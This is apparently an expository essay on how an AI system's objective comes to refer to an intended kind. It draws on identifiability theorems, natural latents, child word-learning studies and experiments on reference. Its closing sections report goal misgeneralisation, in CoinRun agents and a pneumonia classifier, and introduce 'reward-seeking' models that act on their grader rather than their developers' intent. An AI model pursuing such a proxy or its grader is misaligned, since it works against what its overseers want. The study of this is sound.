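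The reordering must preserve the causal relations, which makes it less of a problem. If two latents both cause a third and neither causes the other, a learner may not be able to tell which is which. But a strawberry causes User2's belief, which causes the press, so the order of these three variables is fixed. A designer could therefore resolve the depth ambiguity by picking out the strawberry by its causal role, as "the earliest of the three", without describing a strawberry.

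The unknown function $\psi_j$ matters more. Let $r$ be ripeness on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the agent chooses between a strawberry that is certain to have ripeness 0.6 and an equal chance of 0.1 or 1. An agent that maximises the expected value of $r$ takes the certain strawberry, since the gamble averages 0.55. An agent whose latent is $r^2$ takes the gamble, which averages 0.505, against 0.36 for the certain strawberry. If $\psi_j$ reverses the scale, the agent looks for unripe fruit. We could settle the direction of the scale by showing the agent one ripe and one unripe strawberry and saying which is better, but this would not settle its attitude to risk.

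A designer may also know something about a latent's distribution. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) shows that if the learner fixes the distribution in advance, only transformations that preserve it remain possible. For example, if most strawberries were slightly sour and a few were extremely sweet, reversing the scale would change the distribution's shape, so the learner could detect the reversal.

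None of these theorems determines the boundary of a kind. A learner that recovered sweetness, colour and seed arrangement perfectly could still divide their possible values in many ways. "Strawberry", "fruit" and "red thing" are each a region in the space of those values, and identifying the variables does not select a region.

### Preferences inferred from behaviour

A designer might instead infer what people want from what they do. However, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* noted. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude such rewards.

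They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Suppose a man takes strawberries instead of apples every day. At least three accounts fit:

- he prefers strawberries and chooses what he prefers;
- he prefers apples and always chooses what he likes least;
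- he has no preference and takes strawberries out of habit.

Write $K$ for the length of the shortest description of something. Any account that produces the man's behaviour is also a way of describing that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. And given a description of the behaviour, one can write down the habit account by adding "and he does this whatever he wants". For every planner and reward that fit, therefore,

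$$K(\text{habit account}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on the man. The true account cannot be much simpler than the habit account, and it may well be longer, since it has to describe both his values and his failings. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few extra words, so simplicity hardly counts against the account on which he prefers apples.

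The result still holds if the observer questions the man, because his answers are behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply, such as "people usually choose what they prefer". This rules out a purely behavioural method, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are hard to find, since people make them about one another all the time.

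If the observer can assume that the agent is rational, far fewer possibilities remain. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out the classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions, they fit some utility function $u$, and the only other functions that fit are $au + b$ with $a > 0$. For example, suppose the man is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a strawberry, with nothing otherwise. His utilities for nothing, an apple and a strawberry could be 0, 0.6 and 1, or 5, 11 and 15, but they can't be in the reverse order. His preferences between gambles also determine his attitude to risk.

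In tasks with many steps, a standard result leaves more reward functions open. Let $\Phi$ be any bounded score for states, and let $\gamma < 1$ be the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Changing the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

makes no difference to what an optimal agent does. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts. A bonus for approaching the pedestal, with a matching charge for leaving, is an example. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because both reward functions recommend the same behaviour even if the agent's actions come to have different effects.

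The ambiguity between what an agent wants and what it believes is more troublesome. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt on which someone who knows an agent's utility function and watches it succeed under many interventions can infer its world-model from its choices. In his example, an agent chooses between treatment A, which works only if a hidden condition is present, and treatment B, which works only if it is absent. The agent switches to A once the probability of the condition passes 25%. If the agent values all cures equally, it must believe that A is three times as effective when the condition is present as B is when it is absent. But if it believes that they are equally effective in those cases, it must value a cure by A three times as much. An observer can't tell which is true from the switch alone.

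### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two learners' latents must match, rather than when a learner finds the true latents. They start from Quine's point that models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions. Yet people understand one another, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Some of this agreement may come from training the networks on text and pictures that people made, so Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee agreement.

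Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of the world, such as two separate regions of a gas. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* given $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- *Redundancy:* each part alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

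The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. One can estimate it precisely from either region, and once one knows it, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about the other. Unlike Lewis's natural properties, a natural latent need not be close to fundamental physics, because it qualifies by a statistical pattern.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. The translation theorem states that Alice's latent is certain to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. In the exact case the proof is short:

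1. Suppose that Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ always agree.
2. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Once Bob's latent has a value, therefore, Alice's has only one possible value.
4. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's latent is certain to be a function of his only if it is a function of $X_1$. The same goes for $X_2$, so her latent must satisfy redundancy.

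The theorem tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and records which side came up more often, then does the same again. The bias mediates exactly, since it is the only thing that connects the two batches. The majority side is nearly redundant. Someone who sees only the second batch can usually tell which side won the first, and is on average 0.058 bits short of certainty. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias very close to one half. The theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error:

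$$0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

A model that contains the coin's bias therefore nearly determines which side won, even if it has no variable for the winner.

If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same parts of the world, each latent determines the other. But the latents match only up to relabelling, so Alice's "high" may be Bob's "low". The theorem also doesn't show how to find Bob's latent or make it part of his objective.

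### The withdrawn proof

The redundancy condition above is demanding because each part of the world must determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker, "stochastic" version, which requires only that someone who knows one part would learn nothing more about the latent from the other. In an example from one of their readers, a room's temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether a person gets goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know the temperature. The latent that satisfies the stricter version is roughly "cold enough to fog the mirror", as long as the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperature.

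In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever an approximate latent of the weaker kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind with comparable errors. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe working through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw in one step. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the step and withdrew the proof. The translation theorem assumes the stricter kind of latent, so it does not depend on this proof.

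In August 2026, Lorell produced a new proof with the help of language models and a proof checker. It shows that the stricter latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the weaker one's. A yes-or-no variable carries at most one bit, so for "strawberry or not" this bound is informative only if the weaker latent's errors total less than about 0.0006 bits. Others have since reported much smaller multiples, and the best possible one may be around 2. It is also still unknown how well the translation theorem holds when two learners' predictions agree only approximately, as a person's and an AI's usually would.

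### Strawberries and welfare

Whether "strawberry" is a natural latent depends on which two parts of the world one compares. Suppose one compares the webcam image with the button press, and wax strawberries look real on the webcam. User2 makes ten mistakes in 1,000 scenes, six because of wax strawberries and four from random slips of the hand. One can always tell from the image whether something *looks* like a strawberry, and one can tell from the press in all but four scenes. Once the look is known, the image doesn't help further in predicting the press, because the slips were random. Whether something *is* a strawberry is a less natural latent, because inferring it from the press gives the wrong answer in ten scenes, and the image still helps to predict the press among scenes without a strawberry. The most natural latent between webcam and button is therefore whether something looks like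 a strawberry, which is also true of a plastic copy.

Two halves of the same fruit are a better choice. A laboratory could tell from either half whether it came from a strawberry, so "strawberry" satisfies redundancy. It fails mediation, because the halves of a strawberry also share a variety and ripeness. The argument in steps 1 to 3 still applies, because it used only the redundancy of Alice's latent and the mediation of Bob's. If Bob's latents fully explain what the two halves have in common, they must determine whether the fruit is a strawberry, even if he has no word for it.

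This supports the hope of finding a representation of a strawberry inside an AI's world-model. It doesn't resolve kind ambiguity, though, because "fruit" and "this variety of strawberry" are also redundant across the two halves, so Bob's latents determine them too. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that everyday concepts such as cars and trees can probably be built from natural latents, but only as more complicated structures in which several latents meet different conditions. Strawberries seem to need such a structure, since what strawberries have in common shows up across many fruits, while whether a particular fruit is a strawberry shows up across its parts.

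Welfare is much further from meeting the conditions. Neither a person's medical records nor a list of their friends determines how well their life is going, so redundancy fails. Mediation probably fails too, since an illness that keeps someone at home affects their friendships directly. One could choose two parts of the world that agree better, such as two interviews with the same person a week apart. But both interviews would measure how the person describes their life, and a designer who wanted an AI to promote welfare would want more than good interviews. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI's world-model contains welfare, though this doesn't make welfare unreal.

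### Assumptions that restrict the kind

Every theorem in this area supplements causal signals with an assumption about which hidden variables count as candidates, and several of these assumptions are in effect type constraints. A designer can impose some of these constraints without describing a strawberry. For example, requiring independent, non-Gaussian latents excludes blends such as "sweetness minus size", and looking for what two halves of a fruit have in common excludes User2's belief.

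Interventions seem to be a causal theorist's best hope because they are causal facts. But most of the results assume that each intervention changes one variable, and what counts as one variable depends on how one divides up the world. An experiment that changes only sweetness changes both of the rotated latents. If a learner assumes that nature's interventions usually change one thing at a time, it has a reason to prefer sweetness to the blend, and if the assumption is true, the constraint comes from the world. Squires and colleagues provide a statistical test for some of the assumption's consequences, so a learner can partly check it.

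Facts outside the learner's observations may settle what an objective refers to, as with water in 1750, so the impossibility results don't show that objectives often refer to nothing definite. If User1 writes "make the strawberries sweeter", the instruction is about sweetness, even if the AI's two sensors can't distinguish sweetness from a blend of sweetness and size. A learner's failure to separate two candidates shows that reference is indeterminate only if the learner's data include everything that could fix the reference. That might be true of an AI system whose internal states get their content entirely from its training signal, but it is not true of words that the system adopts from people.

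## Studies of how people fix what a word refers to

People learn most of their words from other people, usually without a definition. In a 1978 study by Carey and Bartlett, an adult pointed children towards a blue tray and an olive-green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". After one or two requests, many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant olive green, and about half still remembered the word five weeks later.

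A child who hears "dog" as Max the Dalmatian runs past faces as much ambiguity about which kind the word names as someone who hears a cat called "nana". Even so, *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) points out that 2- and 3-year-olds usually get such words roughly right from a few examples, often without hearing what the word does not apply to. *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions* (Markman, 2012) argues that children could not learn a language so fast without biases about what words mean.

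### Whole objects, kinds and shapes

The *whole-object assumption* is that a child takes a new word to name an object rather than one of its parts or qualities. Markman and Wachtel tested this in 1988 by showing 3-year-olds an object with a conspicuous part and giving them a new word. The children took the word to name the whole object.

The *taxonomic assumption* is that a word applies to things of the same kind, not to things that merely go together. In 1984, Markman and Hutchinson showed 3-year-olds a German shepherd and called it a "fep". The children preferred to use "fep" for a poodle rather than for a bone, even though dogs and bones go together.

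In 1988, Landau, Smith and Jones found that children also rely heavily on shape. In Smith and Pereira's account of the experiment, 2- and 3-year-olds saw an unfamiliar wooden object and heard "This is a dax." The researchers then showed them objects that matched the first one in shape, size or texture, and asked of each, "Is this a dax?" The children mostly applied the word to objects of the same shape. *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development* (Maugh, 1998), a Los Angeles Times article, describes a later study by Landau's team. Children in that study were more likely to use the word "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, even though either of those could have worked as a comb.

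A learner that went by shape alone would accept User1's plastic strawberries. Some psychologists think children attend to shape because it is a good clue to an object's kind. If so, children should stop relying on shape when they have a better clue. Some evidence suggests that 4-year-olds do this when they can see what an object is for and how that purpose explains its structure.

Shape also doesn't help a child learn a word for a substance such as porridge. Soja (1987), in *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, taught 2-year-olds words for solid objects and for non-solid substances, then asked them to choose another example. For an object word, they chose something with the same shape and size, even if it was made of something else. For a substance word, they chose more of the same substance, whatever its shape. Putnam's speaker had to say "this *liquid*",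 but these children seem to have supplied "object" or "stuff" themselves by looking at the sample. Grammar did not explain the difference, because children who already used the grammar of "a cup" and "some milk" did no better than children who did not, and hearing the new word in a phrase that showed which kind of word it was did not help either.

### Where the biases come from

Markman's argument that children need biases leaves open whether they are born with them. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review 30 years of data on the shape bias. They mention an early proposal that very young children already know something about nouns when they start learning words, describe how explanations changed with new findings, and argue for an account that fits both the old and new data.

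On the main rival view, children learn the shape bias from their first nouns. According to Smith and Pereira, over 70% of the nouns that 2-year-olds typically know each name things that are similar in shape to one another. A child who had learned a few dozen such words one by one could notice the pattern and apply it to the next word.

The timing fits this account. Pereira and Smith report that the bias is weak between 12 and 18 months and grows between 18 and 30 months. *Shape and the first hundred nouns*, in Nursery World, summarises a 2004 study in which Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith tested eight children every three weeks, starting when each child said fewer than 25 nouns. They found that attention to shape increased as the children learned more nouns. The children also began to pick up nouns faster outside the task. The sample is small, and the correlation could mean that learning nouns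 led the children to attend to shape, that attending to shape helped them learn nouns, or both.

Other biases also seem to develop with age. Under the *mutual exclusivity assumption*, children expect a new word to name something they don't already have a name for. Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word learning strategy*, showed infants a car beside an unfamiliar object, a phototube, and said "dax". The oldest infants looked more at the phototube, the 16-month-olds showed no preference, and the 14-month-olds looked more at the car.

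Psychologists also proposed a *basic-level bias*. In Thibaut and Witt's (2023) example, a child who hears a Granny Smith called an "apple" applies the word to apples in general, rather than only to Granny Smiths or to all fruit. Callanan, Repp and colleagues tested children aged three to five in *Children's hypotheses about word meanings* (1994), using a puppet that gave pictures new names. Their results went against the idea that this bias guides preschool children.

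The evidence that children learn the shape bias is fairly good, though a bias that appears late could also come from maturation. It is harder to explain every bias as learned. Children of 13 to 18 months may be able to learn a word from a few exposures before they attend much to shape. And a child can't notice that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape without already dividing the scene into objects. If children do learn the shape bias, a designer might be able to give it to an AI system through training data, but the system would still need some way of dividing up what it observes.

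Whatever their origin, the biases can't be strict rules. *Constraint on word-learning constraints* lists words that a child could learn only by setting aside one of the biases. "Max" names an individual rather than a kind, "milk" names a substance rather than a whole object, and a child who refused to give anything two names could never call a dog both a "dog" and an "animal".

### Three strawberries

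Xu and Tenenbaum replace strict rules with probabilities. Their learner starts with a set of candidate categories, each with a prior probability, and assumes that the speaker draws examples at random from the category the word names. If a category has $|h|$ members, the probability of drawing a particular one is $1/|h|$, so $n$ examples $X$ have the probability

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

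if they all belong to the category, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*, because it favours the smallest category that contains all the examples.

Suppose a shop has 100 pieces of fruit, including 10 strawberries, and someone points out three strawberries and calls each one a "fep". If "fep" means strawberry, the probability of those examples is $(1/10)^3$, or one in a thousand. If it means fruit, the probability is $(1/100)^3$, or one in a million. The three examples therefore favour "strawberry" by 1,000 to 1, whereas a single example would favour it by only 10 to 1.

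This partly answers the earlier difficulty that calling more cats "nana" could never rule out "mammal". If "nana" meant mammal, it would be a suspicious coincidence that the woman used it only for cats, so each further cat she calls "nana" makes "mammal" less probable.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 22 students saw photographs of one or three objects with a new name, and picked out everything else the name applied to from 24 other photographs. In another, an experimenter showed toys to 36 children aged between three and a half and five, and asked about ten other toys one at a time. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles. The results below are averages over all three, with dogs as the example:

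| What had the new name | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The first two rows are the most informative. Three dogs of one breed fit exactly the same categories as one dog, but after seeing three, both adults and children were much less willing to apply the word to other breeds. The experimenter named the single toy three times and each of the three toys once, so the difference in the children's responses was not just due to how often they heard the word. By the same reasoning, three presses for one strawberry should give a learner less information than one press for each of three strawberries.

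After one example, children applied the word to other dogs much less often than adults did. Xu and Tenenbaum take this to suggest that the basic-level bias comes from experience with words.

### How the speaker chose the examples

The size principle assumes that the examples are drawn from the category itself, which may not be true of the button presses in Yudkowsky's example. If User1 picks objects without regard to the category, a strawberry gets a press whether the category is strawberries or fruit. Three presses for strawberries then favour neither category, and only an apple without a press counts against "fruit". The 1,000 to 1 ratio holds if User1 deliberately picks three examples of what he means.

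Frank (2019) derives the size principle from a model of communication instead of from random sampling. He studies simple games in which people identify an object from a set using one or a few words. Roughly, a speaker who wants someone to find a strawberry has little reason to use a word that covers a hundred things when another covers ten, so a hearer can infer that the speaker's word probably has a narrow meaning.

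Children also use a speaker's gaze and reactions to work out what a word means. By 18 months, if an adult looks into a bucket and says "Look, a fep!", a child who was looking at something else takes the word to name the thing in the bucket. In a 1994 study, Tomasello and Barton told children "Let's glip the doll", then performed one action and said "Oops!", then performed another and said "There!" The children took "glip" to mean the second action.

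The "Oops!" experiment bears on depth ambiguity. The learner that tried to predict User2's presses used her mistakes as evidence for the button. The children treated the speaker's mistake as unintended and ignored it. A learner that did the same with User2's slips of the hand would not count them against the strawberry. To do this, it would have to be trying to work out what she meant and be able to recognise her slips.

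### Where the candidate categories come from

The size principle helps a learner choose between categories they already have in mind, but on its own it would lead to bad choices. If five of the ten strawberries are of one variety and all three examples belong to it, the examples favour that variety over strawberries in general by $2^3$, or 8 to 1. But they favour the set of exactly those three strawberries over strawberries in general by $(10/3)^3$, or about 37 to 1.

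Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of objects had the same prior probability, the best hypothesis would always be that the word applies only to the examples. Averaging over all the sets would not help. For every set that contains the three examples and a fourth strawberry, there is a set of the same size with a shoe in place of that strawberry, so the learner would think "fep" was as likely to apply to the shoe as to the strawberry. Generalisation requires a prior that gives most sets almost no probability.

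Even the sizes depend on how the learner already divides the world into things. To say that the shop has ten strawberries, a learner must already be counting strawberries rather than seeds or slices, so the model assumes a sortal. It can't choose between "strawberry" and "strawberry stage" unless someone adds stages to the list of things to count.

After the naming task, Xu and Tenenbaum had the adults rate how similar pairs of objects were, and used the ratings to build the tree of nested categories that their model chooses from. The model therefore explains how people choose between their categories but not why they have those categories. Perfors (2014) says that if people don't behave as such a model predicts, researchers can change the prior to see whether different biases would explain the difference. This helps researchers discover people's biases, but it also makes a good fit weak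 evidence about where the categories come from. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) explicitly set this problem aside by assuming that the learner, who must infer which object a speaker means, sees each object as a member of its basic-level category.

Young children may consider different candidate meanings for a word than adults do. Mandler and McDonough (2000), in *Advancing downward to the basic level*, acted out washing dishes in a toy sink for children of 14, 19 and 24 months, and then gave them another sink and a bathtub. The 14-month-olds washed dishes in both. If a child's narrowest category for a sink also includes bathtubs, seeing more sinks will not teach the child what adults mean by "sink". Xu and Tenenbaum likewise allow that the children in their experiments may have used broader and narrower ranges of similar-looking things rather than the adults' nested kinds. An AI system's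 candidates could differ from both children's and adults', and more examples would then make it more confident in a category its makers did not intend.

### What Mr Frog's word means

The children in these experiments were helping a puppet called Mr Frog, who spoke a different language. "Fep" was not a word in any real language, so the researchers could compare the children's guesses with their model but not with the word's true meaning. Suppose that Mr Frog's people used "fep" for all mammals. Every child who concluded from three different dogs that it meant "dog" would have reasoned well but been wrong. The children's biases would explain why they guessed "dog", but whether the guess was right would depend on how Mr Frog's people used the word.

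Causal and hybrid theorists can therefore both accept all of these results as facts about how hearers work out what a speaker's word already refers to. The biases matter more directly for the people who introduce a word, because nobody has used it before them. If Nana's owner was disposed to think of whole animals, that may be why she had the category "animal" in mind when she named her cat. But this doesn't settle whether the category helped to fix the referent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

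### Wildebeest with poisonous breath

Experiments on adults bear more directly on reference, because a theory of reference should fit how competent speakers use a word. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) reviews several, with mixed results. In one experiment by Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), only 58% of answers about "cat" and similar words fitted the causal theory, and in another 76% did. A significant number of people gave the same answer to two conflicting statements: "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and a statement that Tibby is not a cat but a robot controlled from Mars. Genone and Lombrozo (2012) found that most people used both descriptions and causal history to judge what a word referred to.

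Many such studies ask people what a word refers to. Devitt and Porter object that speaking a language well does not make someone an authority on reference, and that small changes in wording can change the answers. They wanted to see how people used a word instead, and hoped this would vindicate the causal theory.

Their participants read about medieval biologists who described a bull-like animal, the "catoblepas", with a head too heavy to lift, scales on its back and poisonous breath. No such animal ever existed, but the biologists had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. If the description fixes the referent, there were never any catoblepas. If the causal link fixes it, catoblepas are wildebeest. Different groups then did different tasks:

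| Task | Fitted the causal theory | Fitted the descriptive theory | Neither, or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| write what textbooks should say about catoblepas | 30 | 23 | 27 |
| "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described": true or false? | 34 | 4 | – |
| "Catoblepas did not really exist": true or false? | 7 | 33 | – |
| answer both questions in turn | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| choose which statement is true | 22 | 16 | 2 |

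People tended to agree with whichever statement they saw. Of the 62 who answered both questions, 30 said both statements were true and one said both were false. Most of those asked about their confidence were very sure of their answers.

Devitt and Porter conclude that their test was faulty. "Catoblepas" was new to the participants and had no established meaning in their language, so the participants had to guess what the experimenters meant by it. Devitt and Porter still think the results are indirect evidence about real words for kinds, because people would probably guess a sort of meaning that other such words have.

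This inference is reasonable but weak. Some of the apparent contradictions may not have been contradictions. One participant explained that "The creature as described did not exist, but was an actual animal". People also say that Robin Hood did not really exist while allowing that a real outlaw may have inspired the stories, and they need not have changed their minds about whom the name refers to. The writing task avoided suggesting answers to participants, but a third of the answers were unusable. Devitt and Porter classified the answers themselves, although an untrained student agreed with them on 58 of the 80 and disagreed only about which ones to discard. The results count most clearly against the view Devitt had hoped to confirm, that everyone follows the causal theory whenever they meet a new word for a kind.

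### Salmon and water

Tests of familiar words avoid some of these problems. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) described a fish that scientists had made by modifying salmon genes. People were less inclined to count it as salmon in a scientific context than in a legal one. Devitt and Porter consider this the best evidence that both causes and descriptions matter, since the word was familiar and the story realistic.

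Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2020) tested five familiar kind words, including "water" and "tiger". When something looked like the familiar kind but had a different underlying structure, people's use of the words clearly fitted Putnam's view. The researchers also tested the reverse, using a greenish mineral made of H2O that inexplicably stayed solid up to about 800°C. They concluded from such cases that appearance also affects whether something belongs to the kind.

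Devitt and Porter reply that if this H2O behaves so differently, it probably differs from water in some deeper way too. People could then refuse to call it water without contradicting Putnam's theory. A better test would explain the odd appearance. For example, researchers could describe tigers that look unusual only because of where they grew up, and see whether people still call them tigers.

Devitt and Porter now doubt that one theory covers every word for a kind of thing. When biologists say "echidna", they mean a group of animals united by ancestry or genetics, whatever its members look like. "Predator" is probably descriptive, since anything that preys on other animals is one. "Water" and "salmon" are used in both science and everyday life, and Devitt and Porter think a hybrid theory probably fits them best. In their version, the causal link and the description usually pick out the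 same things, and if they differ on a case, there may be no fact about whether the word applies.

If they are right, an instruction to stock a pond with salmon can be clear about ordinary salmon without settling whether the modified fish would be acceptable. Showing the system more ordinary salmon would not settle this, because ordinary salmon fit both the description and the causal link. The person giving the instruction would have to say whether the fish's genes or its look and taste mattered, and might never have thought about it.

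## What AI systems do when the signal and the intended kind come apart

Training can also fail to determine what an AI system should do in some cases, but researchers can construct such a case and observe what the system does. Langosco and colleagues did this in 2022 with CoinRun, the video game in which ACE later queried a person about which goal was correct. They trained agents by rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran to the end anyway.

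Moving the coin distinguishes between two candidate objectives, the coin and the end of the level. An agent that heads for the end of the level would still look the same as one that has merely learned to keep going right, but a level that runs from right to left would distinguish them.

These agents learned to head for the end of the level, which didn't cause the reward and was only where the coin happened to be. Yudkowsky's argument about the strawberry button might lead one to expect a learner to drift along the causal chain instead, from the coin towards the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar failure in a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The hospital isn't on the causal path from the disease to the label either. Presumably pneumonia was more common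 in the images from some hospitals than from others, in which case X-rays from a new hospital would expose the mistake. Both systems learned to track something that accompanied the intended thing and was probably easier to detect.

### A machine whose state the agent can't see

In these examples, behaviour is the main evidence of what the system had learned. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, also looked inside the networks. His tasks use finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed set of states that move from state to state as they receive symbols. The parity automaton, for example, has the states "even" and "odd", and keeps track of whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. The agent plays the following game:

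1. The automaton receives a string of symbols, one at a time.
2. At each step there is an even chance that the agent chooses the symbol. Otherwise the computer draws one at random.
3. The agent sees every symbol, whose turn it is and how many steps remain, but never the state.
4. When the string ends, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an "accepting" state, such as "even", and 0 if it isn't.

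This is a favourable case for learning from a causal signal. The reward depends only on the final state, nobody makes mistakes like User2's, and the agent could always work out the state from the symbols it has seen.

Allchin took three measurements. One is the agent's success rate as a share of the best possible rate. Let $V(q, r)$ be the best achievable chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps to go. It is 1 or 0 when no steps remain, and otherwise

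$$V(q, r) = p \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent chooses, $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that symbol $a$ leads to, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ averages over random symbols. For parity with one step left, this is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ from either state, so it stays at 0.75 for strings of any length. Random play succeeds half the time and therefore scores $0.5/0.75$, or 0.67 of the best.

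The next measurement used a *probe*, a simple classifier, to test whether the automaton's state can be predicted from the activity inside the agent's network. Finally, Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states to check that it could represent them.

The networks were recurrent, so they read one symbol at a time and carried a memory forward. With direct training they identified the state perfectly, even in strings four times as long as any they had trained on. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processed the whole string at once but did no better than chance on the parity of longer strings. Some of what a system can learn about a hidden variable therefore depends on a bias that is built into its design before it receives any reward.

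Training with reward worked much less well than direct training. With a weak training method, the recurrent network scored 0.66 on parity, about the same as random play, and the probe recovered almost nothing about the state. Five times as much training made no difference. On the task of deciding whether a binary number is divisible by three, the same extra training raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95 and made the state readable. A stronger method raised the parity score to about 0.8, but the state was still only partly readable.

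### Why an accurate reward can teach so little

Parity is hard to learn this way because if the computer draws a random symbol after the agent picks one, even and odd are equally likely whatever the agent picked. The reward then gives no information about the agent's choice. If the agent's later choices don't respond to what has happened since, its early choice can matter only if the agent controls every remaining step. If it controls each step with probability $c$ and $s$ steps remain, the chance of this is $c^s$, or about one in a thousand for $c = 0.5$ and $s = 10$.

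Allchin offers this as a possible explanation rather than a proof, since an agent can escape the problem by responding to later symbols. But it suggested a way to predict trouble before training. Parity is a *permutation automaton*, in which no symbol ever takes two different states to the same state, so the automaton never forgets anything about its past. Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained five networks on each:

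| Result | Permutation automata | Other automata |
|---|---|---|
| the probe could not recover the state | 86 | 20 |
| the state was readable but the score was below 0.85 | 8 | 13 |
| the state was readable and the score was 0.85 or more | 9 | 17 |
| total | 103 | 50 |

"Could not recover" means that the probe's accuracy was less than halfway between that of always guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, which are rare among random automata, so the totals don't show how common such failures are in general.

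A high score was a fairly good sign that the network had learned the state. The probe failed to recover the state of 106 automata, but only two of these were among the 28 with scores of 0.85 or more. A low score was much less informative. In a task where the string had to end in 1000, the agent scored only 0.41 although its state was easy to read. In a task based on a barcode checksum, the agent also scored far below the best possible, but there the probe did hardly better than chance, so the agent had apparently never learned the state.

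A state can be readable from a network's activity without guiding what the agent does. Allchin tested this by altering the activity to represent a different state and checking whether the agent's next choice changed to match. In a task where a string had to end in 101, the test covered five networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The choice changed as expected in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random alterations of the same size. In two of the five networks, the alteration worked no better than a random one. The same reward had apparently produced some networks that used the state and others that didn't.

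The probe might also have tested for the wrong division of states. If two states always call for the same action, a network can treat them as one and still act correctly. Allchin merged such states and scored the networks again, and none of the 153 automata changed category. The categories therefore don't depend on keeping those states separate, although a network could still use some other division that the probe would not detect.

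On a task involving divisibility by five, Allchin added a channel that revealed the state on about one step in ten and showed noise on the others. The probe's advantage over guessing rose from 14 percentage points to 38, and to 47 when the network also had to predict what the channel would show. Nobody labeled the informative symbols for the network or specified what they stood for. This is encouraging for causal theorists, because a better causal link did what a description might otherwise have had to do, although somebody who already knew what the state was had to build the channel.

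The automata in these experiments were small, and the largest divisibility task had eleven states. Allchin's trial with language models was preliminary, and no model in it earned a high reward without the state.

### Grader or developer

A large language model probably has the relevant variables. It may well represent the task, the people who set it and the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training. If it represents all three, the question is which of them guides its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeker" for a model that represents its grader and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards. High rewards alone don't make a model a reward-seeker, since, as Turner argued, a system can get them without aiming at them.

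As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developers give the same answers. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed about each:

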